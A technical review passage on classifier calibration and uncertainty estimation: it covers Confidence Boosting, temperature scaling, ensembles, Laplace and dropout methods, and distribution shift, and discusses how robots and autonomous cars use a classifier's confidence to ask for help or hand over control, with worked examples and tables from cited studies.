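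Better calibration might itself improve active learning. In *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025) deliberately worsened a neural network's calibration as it learned to read handwritten digits. The network was less accurate than one trained with their own method, which first selects the images with the highest estimated calibration error for labeling. But they worsened the calibration by scaling each image's scores by a different random amount, which also scrambled the ranking by uncertainty. The experiment therefore can't show that calibration matters when the ranking stays the same.

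Bui and colleagues also tried ordinary recalibration after each round. This required setting aside 20% of the labelled data, which left the network fewer examples to learn from and significantly reduced its accuracy. Labels are scarce in active learning, so a method that needs no held-out data has a practical advantage that it wouldn't have with a large training set.

Random selection is a weak baseline for any of these methods. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a more demanding comparison that also includes an ideal learner, which selects images by the model's true regret. This regret is the part of the model's expected loss that a perfect model would avoid. Researchers can calculate it only when they know the correct probabilities, for example from many people's labels for each image. The gap between a real learner and the ideal one would show how much the real learner's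 choice of images could improve.

The published training times are not a fair comparison either. Training took about 1.5 seconds for the IVM and about ten minutes for the SVM, but the SVM's time includes a search over 12 values for each of two settings, with ten trial fits per combination, or 1,440 fits at about 0.4 seconds each. The IVM is therefore faster because choosing its settings takes less computation, and a robot that kept the SVM's settings fixed between rounds could retrain it quickly.

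### Confidence Boosting

The Oxford group also asked whether a single-model classifier could become more introspective without averaging. In a 2013 workshop paper, *Confidence Boosting*, Triebel, Grimmett and Posner modified AdaBoost, a relative of LogitBoost. AdaBoost combines many decision stumps, each of which compares one feature with a threshold. In each round, it adds the stump with the lowest weighted error.

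Confidence Boosting instead adds the stump with the highest introspection score:

score = (mean uncertainty of wrong answers − mean uncertainty of right answers) / standard deviation of uncertainty

A stump outputs only yes or no, so a sigmoid converts the distance between the feature value and the threshold into a probability. The selected stumps are usually less accurate than AdaBoost's, so the combined classifier needs more of them.

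In a test on "stop" and "lorries prohibited" signs, Confidence Boosting scored 9.1. The other five classifiers had negative scores, from −0.72 for the squared-exponential Gaussian process classifier to about −196,000 for LogitBoost. These scores mean very little. The other classifiers made no mistakes, so there were no errors for the first term of their scores to measure. Confidence Boosting apparently made one mistake in 400 images, and its high score depends on that image.

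In the more informative test, on the unseen sign "roadworks ahead", Confidence Boosting was less certain about its inevitably wrong labels than standard AdaBoost was. But AdaBoost was also fairly uncertain, whereas LogitBoost had been almost completely certain about unseen signs in the group's other experiments, so boosting is not always overconfident. The researchers called their findings preliminary and did not test the method in active learning.

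### The online successor

Mund, Triebel and Cremers ran those tests in *Active Online Confidence Boosting for Efficient Object Classification* (2015). They replaced the earlier score with two measures, overconfidence and underconfidence, because it worked well only when right and wrong answers were about equally common. They defined uncertainty as normalised entropy and confidence as one minus uncertainty. Overconfidence is the average confidence of wrong answers and underconfidence is the average uncertainty of right ones, so a classifier can have both faults at once.

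Their method modifies online gradient boosting, which updates a fixed group of small random forests whenever a new example arrives. Each forest's answer receives an agreement value, and an example with low total agreement gets more weight in the forests that follow. If *h* is the uncertainty and *C* the number of classes, the new agreement values are

right answer: 1 − *h*

wrong answer: −(1 − *h*/(*C* − 1))

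With two classes, a confident mistake gets −1 and a completely uncertain one gets 0. With 17 classes, the values are −1 and −0.94. With this many classes, the method mostly penalizes all mistakes more heavily than the original algorithm does, whatever their confidence.

Mund and colleagues tested the method on six data sets, including 3D scans from a car park ("Begbroke") and images of household objects from a depth camera. They also replaced the fixed threshold for asking questions with one that the program adjusts each round, looking for the point at which the share of mistakes below it equals the share of correct answers above it. The table gives the average error rate over 100 runs. The "random" classifiers learned from randomly chosen examples, and the "active" ones learned from examples they had classified with low confidence.

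| Data set | Gradient, random | Gradient, active | Confidence, random | Confidence, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects | 27.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| Begbroke | 26.7% | 14.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% |
| USPS digits | 15.4% | 11.2% | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| Letters | 26.3% | 18.8% | 11.6% | 8.4% |
| Pen digits | 15.9% | 9.8% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| DNA | 14.1% | 8.7% | 8.1% | 7.2% |

Active Confidence Boosting had the lowest error on every data set, and the researchers say it generally used fewer queries than gradient boosting. It was also less overconfident. But better queries can't explain most of the improvement, because Confidence Boosting beat active gradient boosting on all six data sets even when its examples were chosen at random.

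Active selection lowered the error of gradient boosting by more percentage points than that of Confidence Boosting in every comparison. On the Begbroke scans, the reductions were 12.1 points for gradient boosting and 0.5 points for Confidence Boosting. Gradient boosting had more room to improve because it started with a higher error, but the results don't fit a simple account in which less overconfidence makes active learning more valuable. They fit better with the idea that the new weights produce a more accurate classifier.

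A Gaussian process classifier was still slightly better than active Confidence Boosting where the researchers could compare them. On the DNA data, its error was 5.5%, against 7.2% for active Confidence Boosting. But it took far longer to run, and on most of the other data sets it trained too slowly for the researchers to complete the comparison.

### Neural networks and robots that ask for help

Later robot systems mostly use neural networks, which learn from many more examples and don't come with a predictive variance. *CLEVER* (Lee, Birr and colleagues, 2025), which Triebel co-wrote, describes a system that recognises objects in a stream of images and asks a person for help. According to the paper, the earlier studies by Triebel's group measured only how much accuracy rose per label and never produced a working robot system.

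CLEVER uses large pre-trained networks to outline objects and describe their appearance. For each kind of object, a separate small Bayesian neural network then estimates the probability that the object is present. Each network averages its predictions over many possible settings of its weights, which CLEVER gets using Laplace's method. CLEVER learns an initial prior from synthetic images, and each new round of labels updates the previous result.

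When the normalised entropy exceeds a threshold, the system prompts a person to name the object and show it from several sides. It then uses BatchBALD to select a small part of the new footage for training. BatchBALD favours groups of images on which the plausible networks disagree, so it gives a low score to an image for which every network's prediction is equally uncertain.

The researchers compared three versions on ten household objects and counted the questions each needed to reach 85% precision.

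| Version | Questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Full prior | 1.5 | 0.060 |
| Mean of the prior only | 2.4 | 0.092 |
| Plain network, no prior | 4.3 | 0.177 |

About two thirds of the reduction in questions came from the mean of the prior, which amounts to pre-training on synthetic images. Adding the prior's spread saved another 0.9 questions on average, but that gain is uncertain because there were only five runs, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.9. Pre-training may therefore help at least as much as a better treatment of uncertainty.

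In a separate trial, 13 people brought objects they chose themselves, and the system learned all of them after two questions on average. It also worked on a humanoid robot with an apple, a banana and a T-shirt. Neither trial compared the system with a single-model one. Lee and colleagues had trouble getting calibrated uncertainty for objects that resembled familiar ones, such as a red pear after training on apples. The road sign classifiers had similar trouble with the speed limit sign.

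Uncertainty can also guide the training of the network that controls a robot's movements. Vision-language-action policies take camera images and a written instruction and output movements, and they learn from demonstrations instead of class labels. *RECALL* (2026) calls active learning for these policies "unsolved and under-explored". A robot can request a demonstration whenever several policies disagree, but a physical demonstration takes a person more effort than a label. In robot trials, *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) required less human intervention than such a disagreement rule by first asking a clarifying question and requesting physical help only when the robot had no suitable action. The measure counts each question as one step of intervention, so the actual saving depends on how much effort it takes to answer a question.

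Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, come closest to testing predictive variance on its own. They leave a trained policy unchanged and calculate a Gaussian process variance from its internal representation of each scene. The variance rises with distance from the training data, as it does in a Gaussian process classifier. Calculating it requires no labels or recorded actions, so a well-placed decision boundary can't explain its performance.

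In simulated household tasks, choosing new demonstrations by this variance worked about as well as choosing them by disagreement between two separately trained policies, and scoring was up to about 50 times faster. In an earlier study, the disagreement method had needed at least 22% fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. But Keller and colleagues found that the standard evaluation mostly rewards a method for recognising which tasks have too few demonstrations. It is a poor test of whether the method can pick out difficult situations within a task, because random variation in the robot's movements obscures the differences between situations.

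## Benchmarks of recalibrated and averaged neural networks

The strongest argument against averaging is that engineers can keep a single model and correct its probabilities afterwards. In the stop-or-go experiment, fixing the calibration step lowered the SVMs' costs without any averaging. Such corrections also add almost no prediction time. The usual methods are Platt's sigmoid, isotonic regression and temperature scaling.

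### Isotonic regression and temperature scaling

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts held-out examples by score and gives each object the value 1 and each background patch the value 0. Wherever a value is larger than the next, it replaces both with their average, repeating until the values never decrease. For example, suppose six patches sorted by score have the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third value is larger than the fourth, so both become 0.5, and the corrected probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

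The result is a step function that can follow any rising curve, whereas Platt's method can fit only an S-shape. Fitting it takes more data, because each step depends only on the examples that fall on it. In this example, two background patches are enough to set the lowest probability to exactly zero, which is as dangerous here as in a random forest.

*Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) applied both corrections to the classifiers then in common use. Uncorrected probabilities from boosted trees and SVMs stayed away from 0 and 1, a distortion that Platt's sigmoid fits well. Neural networks and averaged ("bagged") trees needed little correction. After correction, boosted trees, random forests and SVMs gave the best probabilities, so two of the three best methods on familiar data were single-model methods.

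Temperature scaling is the simplest way to recalibrate a neural network. The network computes one score, or logit, per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. Temperature scaling first divides every score by a constant *T*, which engineers choose to maximize the likelihood of the correct classes on held-out examples. Without scaling, scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. With *T* = 2, the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

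A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, but neither changes which score is largest, so the predicted label stays the same. With two classes, temperature scaling is Platt's sigmoid without the offset *B*. With more classes, it can occasionally change which of two images gets the higher confidence, but the fitting doesn't ensure that this change is an improvement.

Expected calibration error is the usual test of a correction. Here is the calculation for an invented classifier with 1,000 answers in three bins.

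| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 200 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.014 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.040 |

The weighted gaps add up to a calibration error of 0.084. Lowering the mean confidences to 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90 would reduce it to zero. But the top bin might contain 250 familiar images, 99% of them classified correctly, and 250 unfamiliar ones, 81% of them classified correctly. Accuracy in the bin would still average 90%, so the calibration error would be zero even though the classifier was overconfident about the unfamiliar images.

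### Pedestrian detectors with and without Gaussian processes

The Oxford group's 2013 paper prompted a direct comparison. In *Introspective Classification for Pedestrian Detection*, Blair, Thompson and Robertson (2014) converted the scores of a leading AdaBoost-based pedestrian detector into probabilities in three ways: with a fixed sigmoid, Platt's method and isotonic regression. They also trained GPCs on the same 5,120 features per image window. The test set had 288 photographs containing 589 pedestrians.

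| Detector | Missed pedestrians | False alarms | Squared error | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost, fixed sigmoid | 46 | 326 | 0.797 | 0.058 |
| AdaBoost, Platt | 62 | 93 | 0.331 | 0.058 |
| AdaBoost, isotonic | 68 | 64 | 0.346 | 0.061 |
| AdaBoost, then GPC | 84 | 118 | 0.410 | varies |
| GPC, squared-exponential | 60 | 1,030 | 0.595 | 142 |
| GPC, linear | 89 | 4,792 | 0.978 | 120 |
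| SVM, fixed sigmoid | 104 | 548 | 0.691 | 0.45 |

The detector's scores run from about −200 to 200. At a score of 20, the fixed sigmoid is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1, so all stronger detections get the same confidence. Platt's method and isotonic regression mostly fixed this problem and more than halved the squared error, with almost no extra computation. The squared-exponential GPC took about 2,400 times as long and had a larger squared error than either.

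Blair and colleagues compute squared error over each classifier's own detections, on a scale from 0 to 2, so the score depends partly on the classifier's share of false alarms. A detector that was completely certain of every detection would have a squared error of twice that share. This would be 0.30 for the Platt-corrected detector, slightly better than its actual 0.331, and 1.32 for the squared-exponential GPC, more than double its actual 0.595. The GPC was therefore often uncertain about its false alarms, as Grimmett and colleagues would expect, but it raised eleven times as many as the Platt-corrected detector. Assigning a probability of 0.5 to every detection would have given the GPC a squared error of 0.5, better than its actual score.

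In the slides for their talk, Blair and colleagues judged Gaussian processes "arguably not worth extra computational cost", even if AdaBoost first discards most of the image. However, *Improving Reliability of Object Detectors*, a later summary of their project from the British defence research programme UDRC, recommends a fast AdaBoost detector followed by a Gaussian process classifier. In the 2014 test, that combination missed more pedestrians, raised more false alarms and had a larger squared error than AdaBoost with Platt's method.

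### How a neural network gets a predictive variance

An ordinary neural network is a single-model classifier because training gives it one fixed set of weights. Averaging over every plausible set is impossible with millions of weights, so researchers approximate the average.

Monte Carlo dropout adapts dropout, a training technique that switches off random units at each step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. It keeps dropout on after training, runs the same image through the network many times with different units switched off each time, and averages the probabilities.

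A **deep ensemble** averages the probabilities from a set of networks trained separately, with different random starting weights or with the data in a different order.

The **Laplace approximation** starts from one trained network, with weights *ω*\*, and measures how quickly the probability of the weights falls as they move away from that solution:

log p(*ω* | data) ≈ log p(*ω*\* | data) − ½ (*ω* − *ω*\*)ᵀ *H* (*ω* − *ω*\*)

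The matrix *H* describes the curvature at the peak. The formula is a Gaussian with mean *ω*\* and covariance *H*⁻¹, from which the program samples weights. For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1 and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5, so the data determine the first weight more precisely. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has about a million weights, and its part of *H* has about a trillion entries. Researchers therefore approximate that part, for example by combining two matrices of about a million entries each.

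A **distance-aware output layer** replaces only the network's last step. A single network still converts the image into a list of features, but a Gaussian process computes the scores from them. With a suitable kernel, the variance rises as the features move away from those of the training images.

| Method | What it averages over | Networks to train | Cost of one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | nothing | 1 | 1 pass |
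| Monte Carlo dropout | one network with random units switched off | 1 | 20–50 passes |
| Deep ensemble | separately trained networks | 3–5 | 3–5 passes |
| Laplace approximation | weights close to one solution | 1 | 20–50 sets of weights |
| Gaussian process output layer | functions from features to scores | 1 | 1 pass and a variance calculation |

*Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) compares its method with ensembles of three networks, 20 dropout passes and 20 Laplace samples. If each pass takes 10 milliseconds and the passes run one after another, 20 passes take 0.2 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time, compared with 0.4 metres for an ensemble of three. Engineers can reduce the computation for dropout and Laplace sampling by applying them only to the last layers, because the earlier layers then run only once.

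Dropout and the Laplace approximation both produce variations of a single trained network. If that network relies on a misleading cue, such as the pavement behind every pedestrian, the variations will probably rely on it too. Separately trained networks are more likely to rely on different cues, but they may still share the same one.

### Familiar data

Guo and colleagues popularized temperature scaling. In 2017 they showed that the neural networks of the time were systematically overconfident, as Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner recount in *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025). In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that newer designs, such as vision transformers, were much better calibrated and kept their calibration better under distribution shift.

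Hekler and colleagues then found underconfidence in still newer networks. They tested three established designs and three current ones on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. ConvNeXt, a current design, was right 86.2% of the time but had a calibration error of 0.094 because it was underconfident. An older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an error of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the transformer.

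Averaging usually lowers confidence, so it is unlikely to correct underconfidence. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) tests this on brain scans. Two underconfident networks had calibration errors of about 0.066 and 0.072 with a single pass. Temperature scaling, with an average temperature of 0.62, reduced these to 0.020 and 0.016, while averaging 20 dropout passes raised them slightly to 0.070 and 0.074. The paper describes the two methods as alternative ways to restore calibration, but only temperature scaling did so.

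Averaging can still improve the ranking while it makes calibration worse. *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) compares one dropout pass with the mean of 20 on 600 images:

| Measure | 1 pass | Mean of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 28 | 44 |
| Area under the curve | 0.987 | 0.994 |
| Squared error | 0.0454 | 0.0427 |
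| Calibration error | 0.090 | 0.139 |

The area under the curve is the chance that the network ranks a random fake and a random genuine image in the right order. The averaged predictions ranked the images better and had a slightly lower squared error, but they were worse calibrated and mislabelled more images at the standard cut-off. This suggests that the averaged probabilities were more informative but on the wrong scale, which a fitted correction could repair. An engineer who averages predictions may therefore also need to recalibrate them.

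*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest current comparison of corrections. It covers dozens of methods, which were fitted to the held-out predictions of existing classifiers and scored on test data in nearly 2,000 experiments. Smooth curves did better than methods that sort predictions into bins, and general-purpose learning programs were not competitive. The methods were ranked mainly by how much they reduced squared error, because a correction can lower the calibration error by discarding useful information. Only 41 of the experiments used images and the rest used tables of data, so the results apply more to business and medical records than to robot vision.

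On familiar data, a single temperature is usually enough for calibration. The remaining error is about 0.02, so averaging networks can improve calibration only slightly, and the extra computation is worthwhile only if it improves ranking. But because that error is an average, it doesn't establish that a probability of 0.001 is accurate, which is the value a robot with *K* = 999 acts on.

### Far from the training data

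No temperature can prevent a standard network from assigning very high confidence to extreme inputs. Most networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network is linear within each of many regions of the input space. An input that moves away in a fixed direction eventually stays within one region, where the gap between the largest score and the others normally grows in proportion to the distance. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that the confidence therefore approaches 1 in almost every direction.

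Suppose two classes differ in score by 1 + 0.5*d* at distance *d*. The confidence is 0.88 at a distance of 2 and 0.99998 at a distance of 20. With a temperature of *T* = 2, the confidence still reaches 0.99998, but at a distance of 42.

Kristiadi and colleagues offered a partial remedy in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020). They placed a Gaussian distribution over the network's weights, and a Laplace approximation of the last layer can be enough. The confidence then levels off below 1, as in a linear Gaussian process classifier, but that level may be as high as 0.9999.

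Far from the training data, each ReLU network in an ensemble assigns nearly all its probability to one class, so the average depends entirely on whether the networks predict the same class. If three of five networks predict "car" and two predict "pedestrian", the ensemble's confidence in "car" is about 0.6, and if all five predict "car", it is about 1.

A single model can also avoid the problem if its corrected confidence doesn't have to rise with the raw score. In *Reducing Overconfidence Predictions in Autonomous Driving Perception*, Melotti, Premebida and colleagues (2022) build histograms of a trained network's scores for pedestrians, cars and cyclists, and smooth them with a small constant. For a new object, they use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each class given its score. If a score falls outside the range seen in training, only the constant is left for every class, so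 the probabilities should be equal if the classes have equal priors. The method needs one pass through the network and no retraining.

Real photographs may never come near these limits, because camera pixels have a fixed range, so the methods also need tests on actual objects.

### Bayesian networks on household and industrial objects

Triebel's later group at the German Aerospace Center applied Bayesian neural networks to robot vision. *Introspective Robot Perception using Smoothed Predictions from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Feng, Durner and colleagues, 2022; first presented in 2019) adds three layers to ResNet-50, a standard image network, and compares dropout with the Laplace approximation, using 50 samples for each prediction. The dropout version learns its own dropout rates.

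The researchers trained the networks on public images of household objects in 51 categories and tested them on their own recordings of other objects in the same categories. All versions were right only about 57% of the time. The researchers then measured how well uncertainty separated correct answers from mistakes, and correct answers from answers about objects in new categories. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

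| Network | Mistakes | New categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 0.750 | 0.664 |
| Dropout | 0.775 | 0.783 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.779 | 0.782 |

The gain was small for mistakes and substantial for new categories, where the theory predicts that averaging will help most. But the comparison mixes several changes. The original network didn't have the three additional layers, and the researchers chose the best of three uncertainty measures for each result. One of these, mutual information, measures disagreement between samples, so it is useful only for an averaging network.

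A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of averaging. Feng and colleagues used T-LESS, a collection of similar-looking industrial parts, and ran the network with dropout either on or off during prediction. They then passed the probabilities to a conditional random field, a model that adjusts the labels of all the objects in a scene to fit what is known about the scene as a whole, in this case a list of the parts present.

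| Prediction | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with scene information |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout off, 1 pass | 58.5% | 68.6% |
| Dropout on, mean of 50 passes | 60.4% | 76.4% |

Averaging alone added two percentage points. Scene information added another 16 points to the averaged predictions but only ten to the unaveraged ones, probably because the unaveraged ones were overconfident. If a network assigns the wrong part a probability of 0.99, scene information can hardly change the answer, whereas at 0.6 it easily can. Temperature scaling might have produced some of the same benefit, but the researchers did not test it, and they used only four scenes.

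The group also used the network to label new images of the parts for its own further training. For each network, they kept the labels above a confidence threshold chosen so that 95% should be correct. The original ResNet-50 yielded about 1,000 images with 93% correct labels, and the Bayesian network about 1,600 with 96%. Because each threshold was set by target accuracy, the Bayesian network's advantage isn't just due to the scale of its confidence values. Together with manual labels for 3% of the real images, the automatic labels raised accuracy to 72.5%, close to the 72.8% reached with manual labels for all 30,000.

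On the household objects, accuracy was 79.0% with 3% of the images labelled automatically, compared with 91.7% for manual labels. The network was most confident about categories it already classified well, so the selected images included too few examples of the others. Selecting images by confidence can therefore unbalance the training set even when the confidence in each answer is reliable.

Triebel also co-wrote *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019), which uses a Gaussian process to learn the recalibration correction for any classifier that outputs confidences. Here the Gaussian process receives the confidences, not the images, so it can't detect whether an image is far from the training data.

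### Distribution shift

Ovadia and colleagues (2019) made the classic comparison under distribution shift. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) summarises their results as showing that recalibration after training fell short under shift, while ensembles stayed better calibrated. For example, a temperature fitted to clear images does not account for the effects of fog.

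Hekler and colleagues found that recalibration can make calibration worse. They used 95 corrupted versions of the ImageNet test set, with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. For EVA, a current network, temperature scaling raised the calibration error by 0.018 at the fourth severity level and by 0.034 at the fifth.

Recalibration can make confidence estimates less accurate in new conditions because current networks are underconfident. Suppose a network has an average confidence of 0.80 and is right 88% of the time, so engineers choose a temperature that raises its average confidence to 0.88. In fog, its accuracy falls to 75%, but its average confidence falls only to 0.76 without the correction and 0.85 with it. The uncorrected network is now off by 0.01 and the corrected one by 0.10. The uncorrected network is still not trustworthy, because its underconfidence happens to offset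 the effect of fog at this severity and would not at others.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested networks on real changes in data instead of artificial corruption. They trained 420 networks for eight tasks, with shifts such as new hospital scanners, different tissue stains and unfamiliar locations. They built each ensemble from three of the trained networks, chosen at random. The ensembles were better calibrated than their members on both familiar and shifted data, whichever correction the researchers used.

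Temperature scaling each network before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while scaling the average gave better calibration on familiar data. To see why, suppose three calibrated networks each give a familiar image a confidence of 0.9, but their average is right 94% of the time because some of their mistakes cancel out. A temperature fitted to the average raises 0.9 to 0.94. On an unfamiliar image, the networks give the same class confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, which average to 0.67. The fitted temperature raises this to 0.70, partly reversing the drop in confidence caused by their disagreement.

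*JUCAL* fits two constants, which avoids the choice between recalibrating the networks before or after averaging them. The first is a single temperature applied to every network, which mainly adjusts the uncertainty each one expresses. The second adjusts the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between them. Both are fitted on held-out data, so their accuracy under a large shift depends on how well disagreement on familiar images predicts disagreement on unfamiliar ones.

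Roschewitz and colleagues also found ways to improve a single network with less computation. One was to add photographs of textures to the data used to fit the correction, about one for every ten ordinary images. These textures, which were unrelated to the task, improved calibration under shift but often worsened it on familiar data. They generally did not help ensembles. A second method was to discourage extreme probabilities during training with two penalties, label smoothing and entropy regularisation. On two of the data sets, this halved the calibration error of uncorrected networks under shift. Starting from a large pre-trained network also helped, whichever correction followed.

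A distance-based correction did less well, and its effect varied by task. It adjusts the temperature according to how far an image's features are from those of the nearest training images. It helped considerably on mammograms, made some corrections worse on tissue slides and changed little on most of the other tasks.

The study did not include Bayesian networks, but Roschewitz and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Seligmann and colleagues in which ensembles were more effective under shift than any single Bayesian method. Ensembles of a few networks therefore have the best support among the averaging methods, and under moderate shift they provide a benefit that a temperature fitted to familiar data does not. They also need far fewer passes than dropout with its usual settings.

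### Severe corruption

None of these methods restored calibration in the harshest of the recent tests. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) studied 16 networks that convert satellite and aerial images into features. They left these networks unchanged and trained only a simple output layer for each task, much as robot systems such as CLEVER place small classifiers on top of large pre-trained networks. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur to the images at five levels of severity.

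Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth, while confidence stayed far too high. At the third level, temperature scaling slightly raised the average calibration error, from 0.400 to 0.403 for networks pre-trained on satellite or aerial images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose networks.

Ensembles of five output layers helped somewhat at the third level. For one network, Prithvi, they lowered the calibration error by 0.026 at that level but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. This is a weak test of ensembles because all five members received the same features and training a linear output layer has essentially one best solution, so their predictions could not differ much. Separately trained networks might have done better.

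The Gaussian process output layer roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy, but its error on clear images was 0.108, compared with 0.036 for the ordinary layer. The experiment doesn't show whether the Gaussian process was less confident on unfamiliar images in particular or on all images. Raising the ordinary layer's temperature until its error on clear images matched that of the Gaussian process would help to distinguish the two. The researchers had to use a linear kernel because a distance-based one gave unstable results. With a linear kernel, confidence doesn't return to an even split far from the training data, so the test provides little evidence about the kind of layer that theory recommends.

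Deferral didn't solve the problem either, because the gain in accuracy from withholding the least confident 10% of answers shrank to nothing as the corruption grew. This is partly because deferring a few answers can't help much when most are wrong. If 85 of 100 answers are wrong, perfect deferral of ten leaves 75 mistakes among 90 answers, and accuracy rises only from 15% to 17%. But confidence also became a worse guide to mistakes. A second measure compares a network's ranking of its answers by confidence with a perfect ranking, across all rates of deferral. It is zero for a perfect ranking, and it rose from 0.038 on clear images to 0.187 at the third level of cloud.

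The networks' features may explain this. In networks pre-trained on satellite or aerial images, corruption changed the arrangement of the features relatively little, and the changes that did occur hardly affected confidence. About 14% of these networks' test answers were wrong and highly confident despite a large change in the image's features, compared with 6% for general-purpose networks. An output layer, whether or not it averages, can't react to corruption that doesn't change the features it receives. The evidence is only a correlation, and one network, Panopticon, made the fewest overconfident mistakes of all even though the arrangement of its features changed similarly little.

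For a robot, a muddy lens could have the same effect as heavy cloud. Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing deferral on signals other than the classifier's confidence, such as the distance between an image's features and those of the training images. Some robots instead use a separate program that learns to predict the classifier's failures.

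## Trials on robots

Roboticists have tested classifiers' own uncertainty on cars, drones and small wheeled robots, along with several methods that don't rely on the classifier's confidence, such as a separate failure predictor. A robot that slows down or turns away because of an uncertain answer changes the images it receives next, so it may recover from a mistake or make it worse. Trials on robots can capture this effect, which a fixed collection of images can't, but most of the studies below leave it out because researchers recorded a drive first and worked out the robot's decisions afterwards.

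### Judging terrain after a short drive

The most direct use of the Oxford group's idea in field robotics is a system that judges which ground a robot can cross. In *Learning to assess terrain from human demonstration using an introspective Gaussian-process classifier* (Berczi, Posner and Barfoot, 2015), an operator briefly drove a robot and supervised the collection of examples of traversable and untraversable ground. The robot then used a Gaussian process classifier (GPC) to judge new terrain. The team, which included Posner, a co-author of the Oxford papers on introspection, chose the GPC because they expected it to estimate uncertainty better than other classifiers would.

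In theory, model averaging suits this task well, because a short drive provides few examples and an operator can't demonstrate every ditch and fence. If the GPC's prediction for unfamiliar ground is uncertain, the robot can go around it or call the operator.

Berczi and colleagues report that their system was more accurate than existing methods on real data and gave better uncertainty estimates. But it also used more features to describe terrain than earlier methods did. Better features can improve accuracy and uncertainty estimates with any classifier, for example by separating tall grass from a rock of the same height. Isolating the effect of averaging requires comparing the GPC with a support vector machine (SVM) on the same features. One would also need driving trials to find out how often the better estimates keep a robot from getting stuck.

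Berczi and Barfoot then moved to an easier problem in *It's Like Déjà Vu All over Again* (2016), where the robot repeats paths that someone has already driven and only has to detect what has changed along them. The classifier learns each place separately and improves over time, but the robot can no longer judge terrain away from the path.

### Predicting a detector's performance from earlier drives

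A car that repeats its routes can also keep a record of where its detector fails. *Fit for Purpose?* (Gurău, Tong and Posner, 2016) introduced such records. Gurău, Rao and colleagues tested them with two pedestrian detectors in *Learn from experience* (2017). They recommend the records over a detector's own uncertainty, which they consider often wrong in practice, especially on data unlike the training set. They cite in support the Oxford group's 2016 study, which Posner also co-wrote.

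For each location, the method estimates *θ*, the probability that the detector succeeds there. It starts by treating every value of *θ* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A correct detection counts as a success, and a false alarm or a missed pedestrian counts as a failure. After *k* successes in *n* observations, the distribution of *θ* is

Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*)

The robot considers its detector to be failing if *θ* is below a threshold, *τ*. It computes the probability of this from the distribution and then drives or hands over, whichever has the lower expected loss, as in the stop-or-go rule. With *τ* = 0.6, three invented records lead to these decisions:

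| Record | Probability that *θ* is below 0.6 | Equal losses | Driving error three times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| no observations | 0.60 | hand over | hand over |
| 7 successes in 10 | 0.30 | drive | hand over |
| 70 successes in 100 | 0.02 | drive | drive |

The second and third records have the same success rate but differ in how much evidence supports it. The method therefore averages over plausible success rates for the detector at a place, as a GPC averages over plausible latent scores for an image.

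Gurău and colleagues retrieved records in two ways. The location method uses all past observations within a set distance of the car's GPS position, so it can predict trouble before the trip begins. Early warning is valuable because drivers can need 15 seconds to resume control and 40 seconds to stabilise the car, according to research they cite. At 50 km/h, the car covers about 210 metres in 15 seconds. The appearance method searches past drives for images that match the current view, so on a night drive it uses records from earlier night drives. This method is more selective but can't predict as far ahead.

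The test data were 70,000 images from eight drives along one route in Milton Keynes, England, which covered 60 km over six months. One detector was an SVM and the other a neural network. There were too many images to label by hand, so the researchers compared each detector's output with pedestrians found by a laser scanner. They made predictions for each drive using data from the other seven. The table shows the results at *τ* = 0.6 with equal losses. A critical error means driving when the image has at least one false or missed detection. The rows for always driving and the last column are calculated from the published figures. The sums of those figures imply that the other percentages are shares of all images.

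| Detector and method | Route driven | Needless handovers | Critical errors | Errors per image driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, location | 6.6% | 51.4% | 1.4% | 21% |
| SVM, appearance | 41.3% | 27.7% | 12.4% | 30% |
| SVM, always driving | 100% | 0% | 43.4% | 43% |
| Network, location | 16.6% | 39.7% | 6.9% | 41% |
| Network, appearance | 32.7% | 30.7% | 14.1% | 43% |
| Network, always driving | 100% | 0% | 50.6% | 51% |

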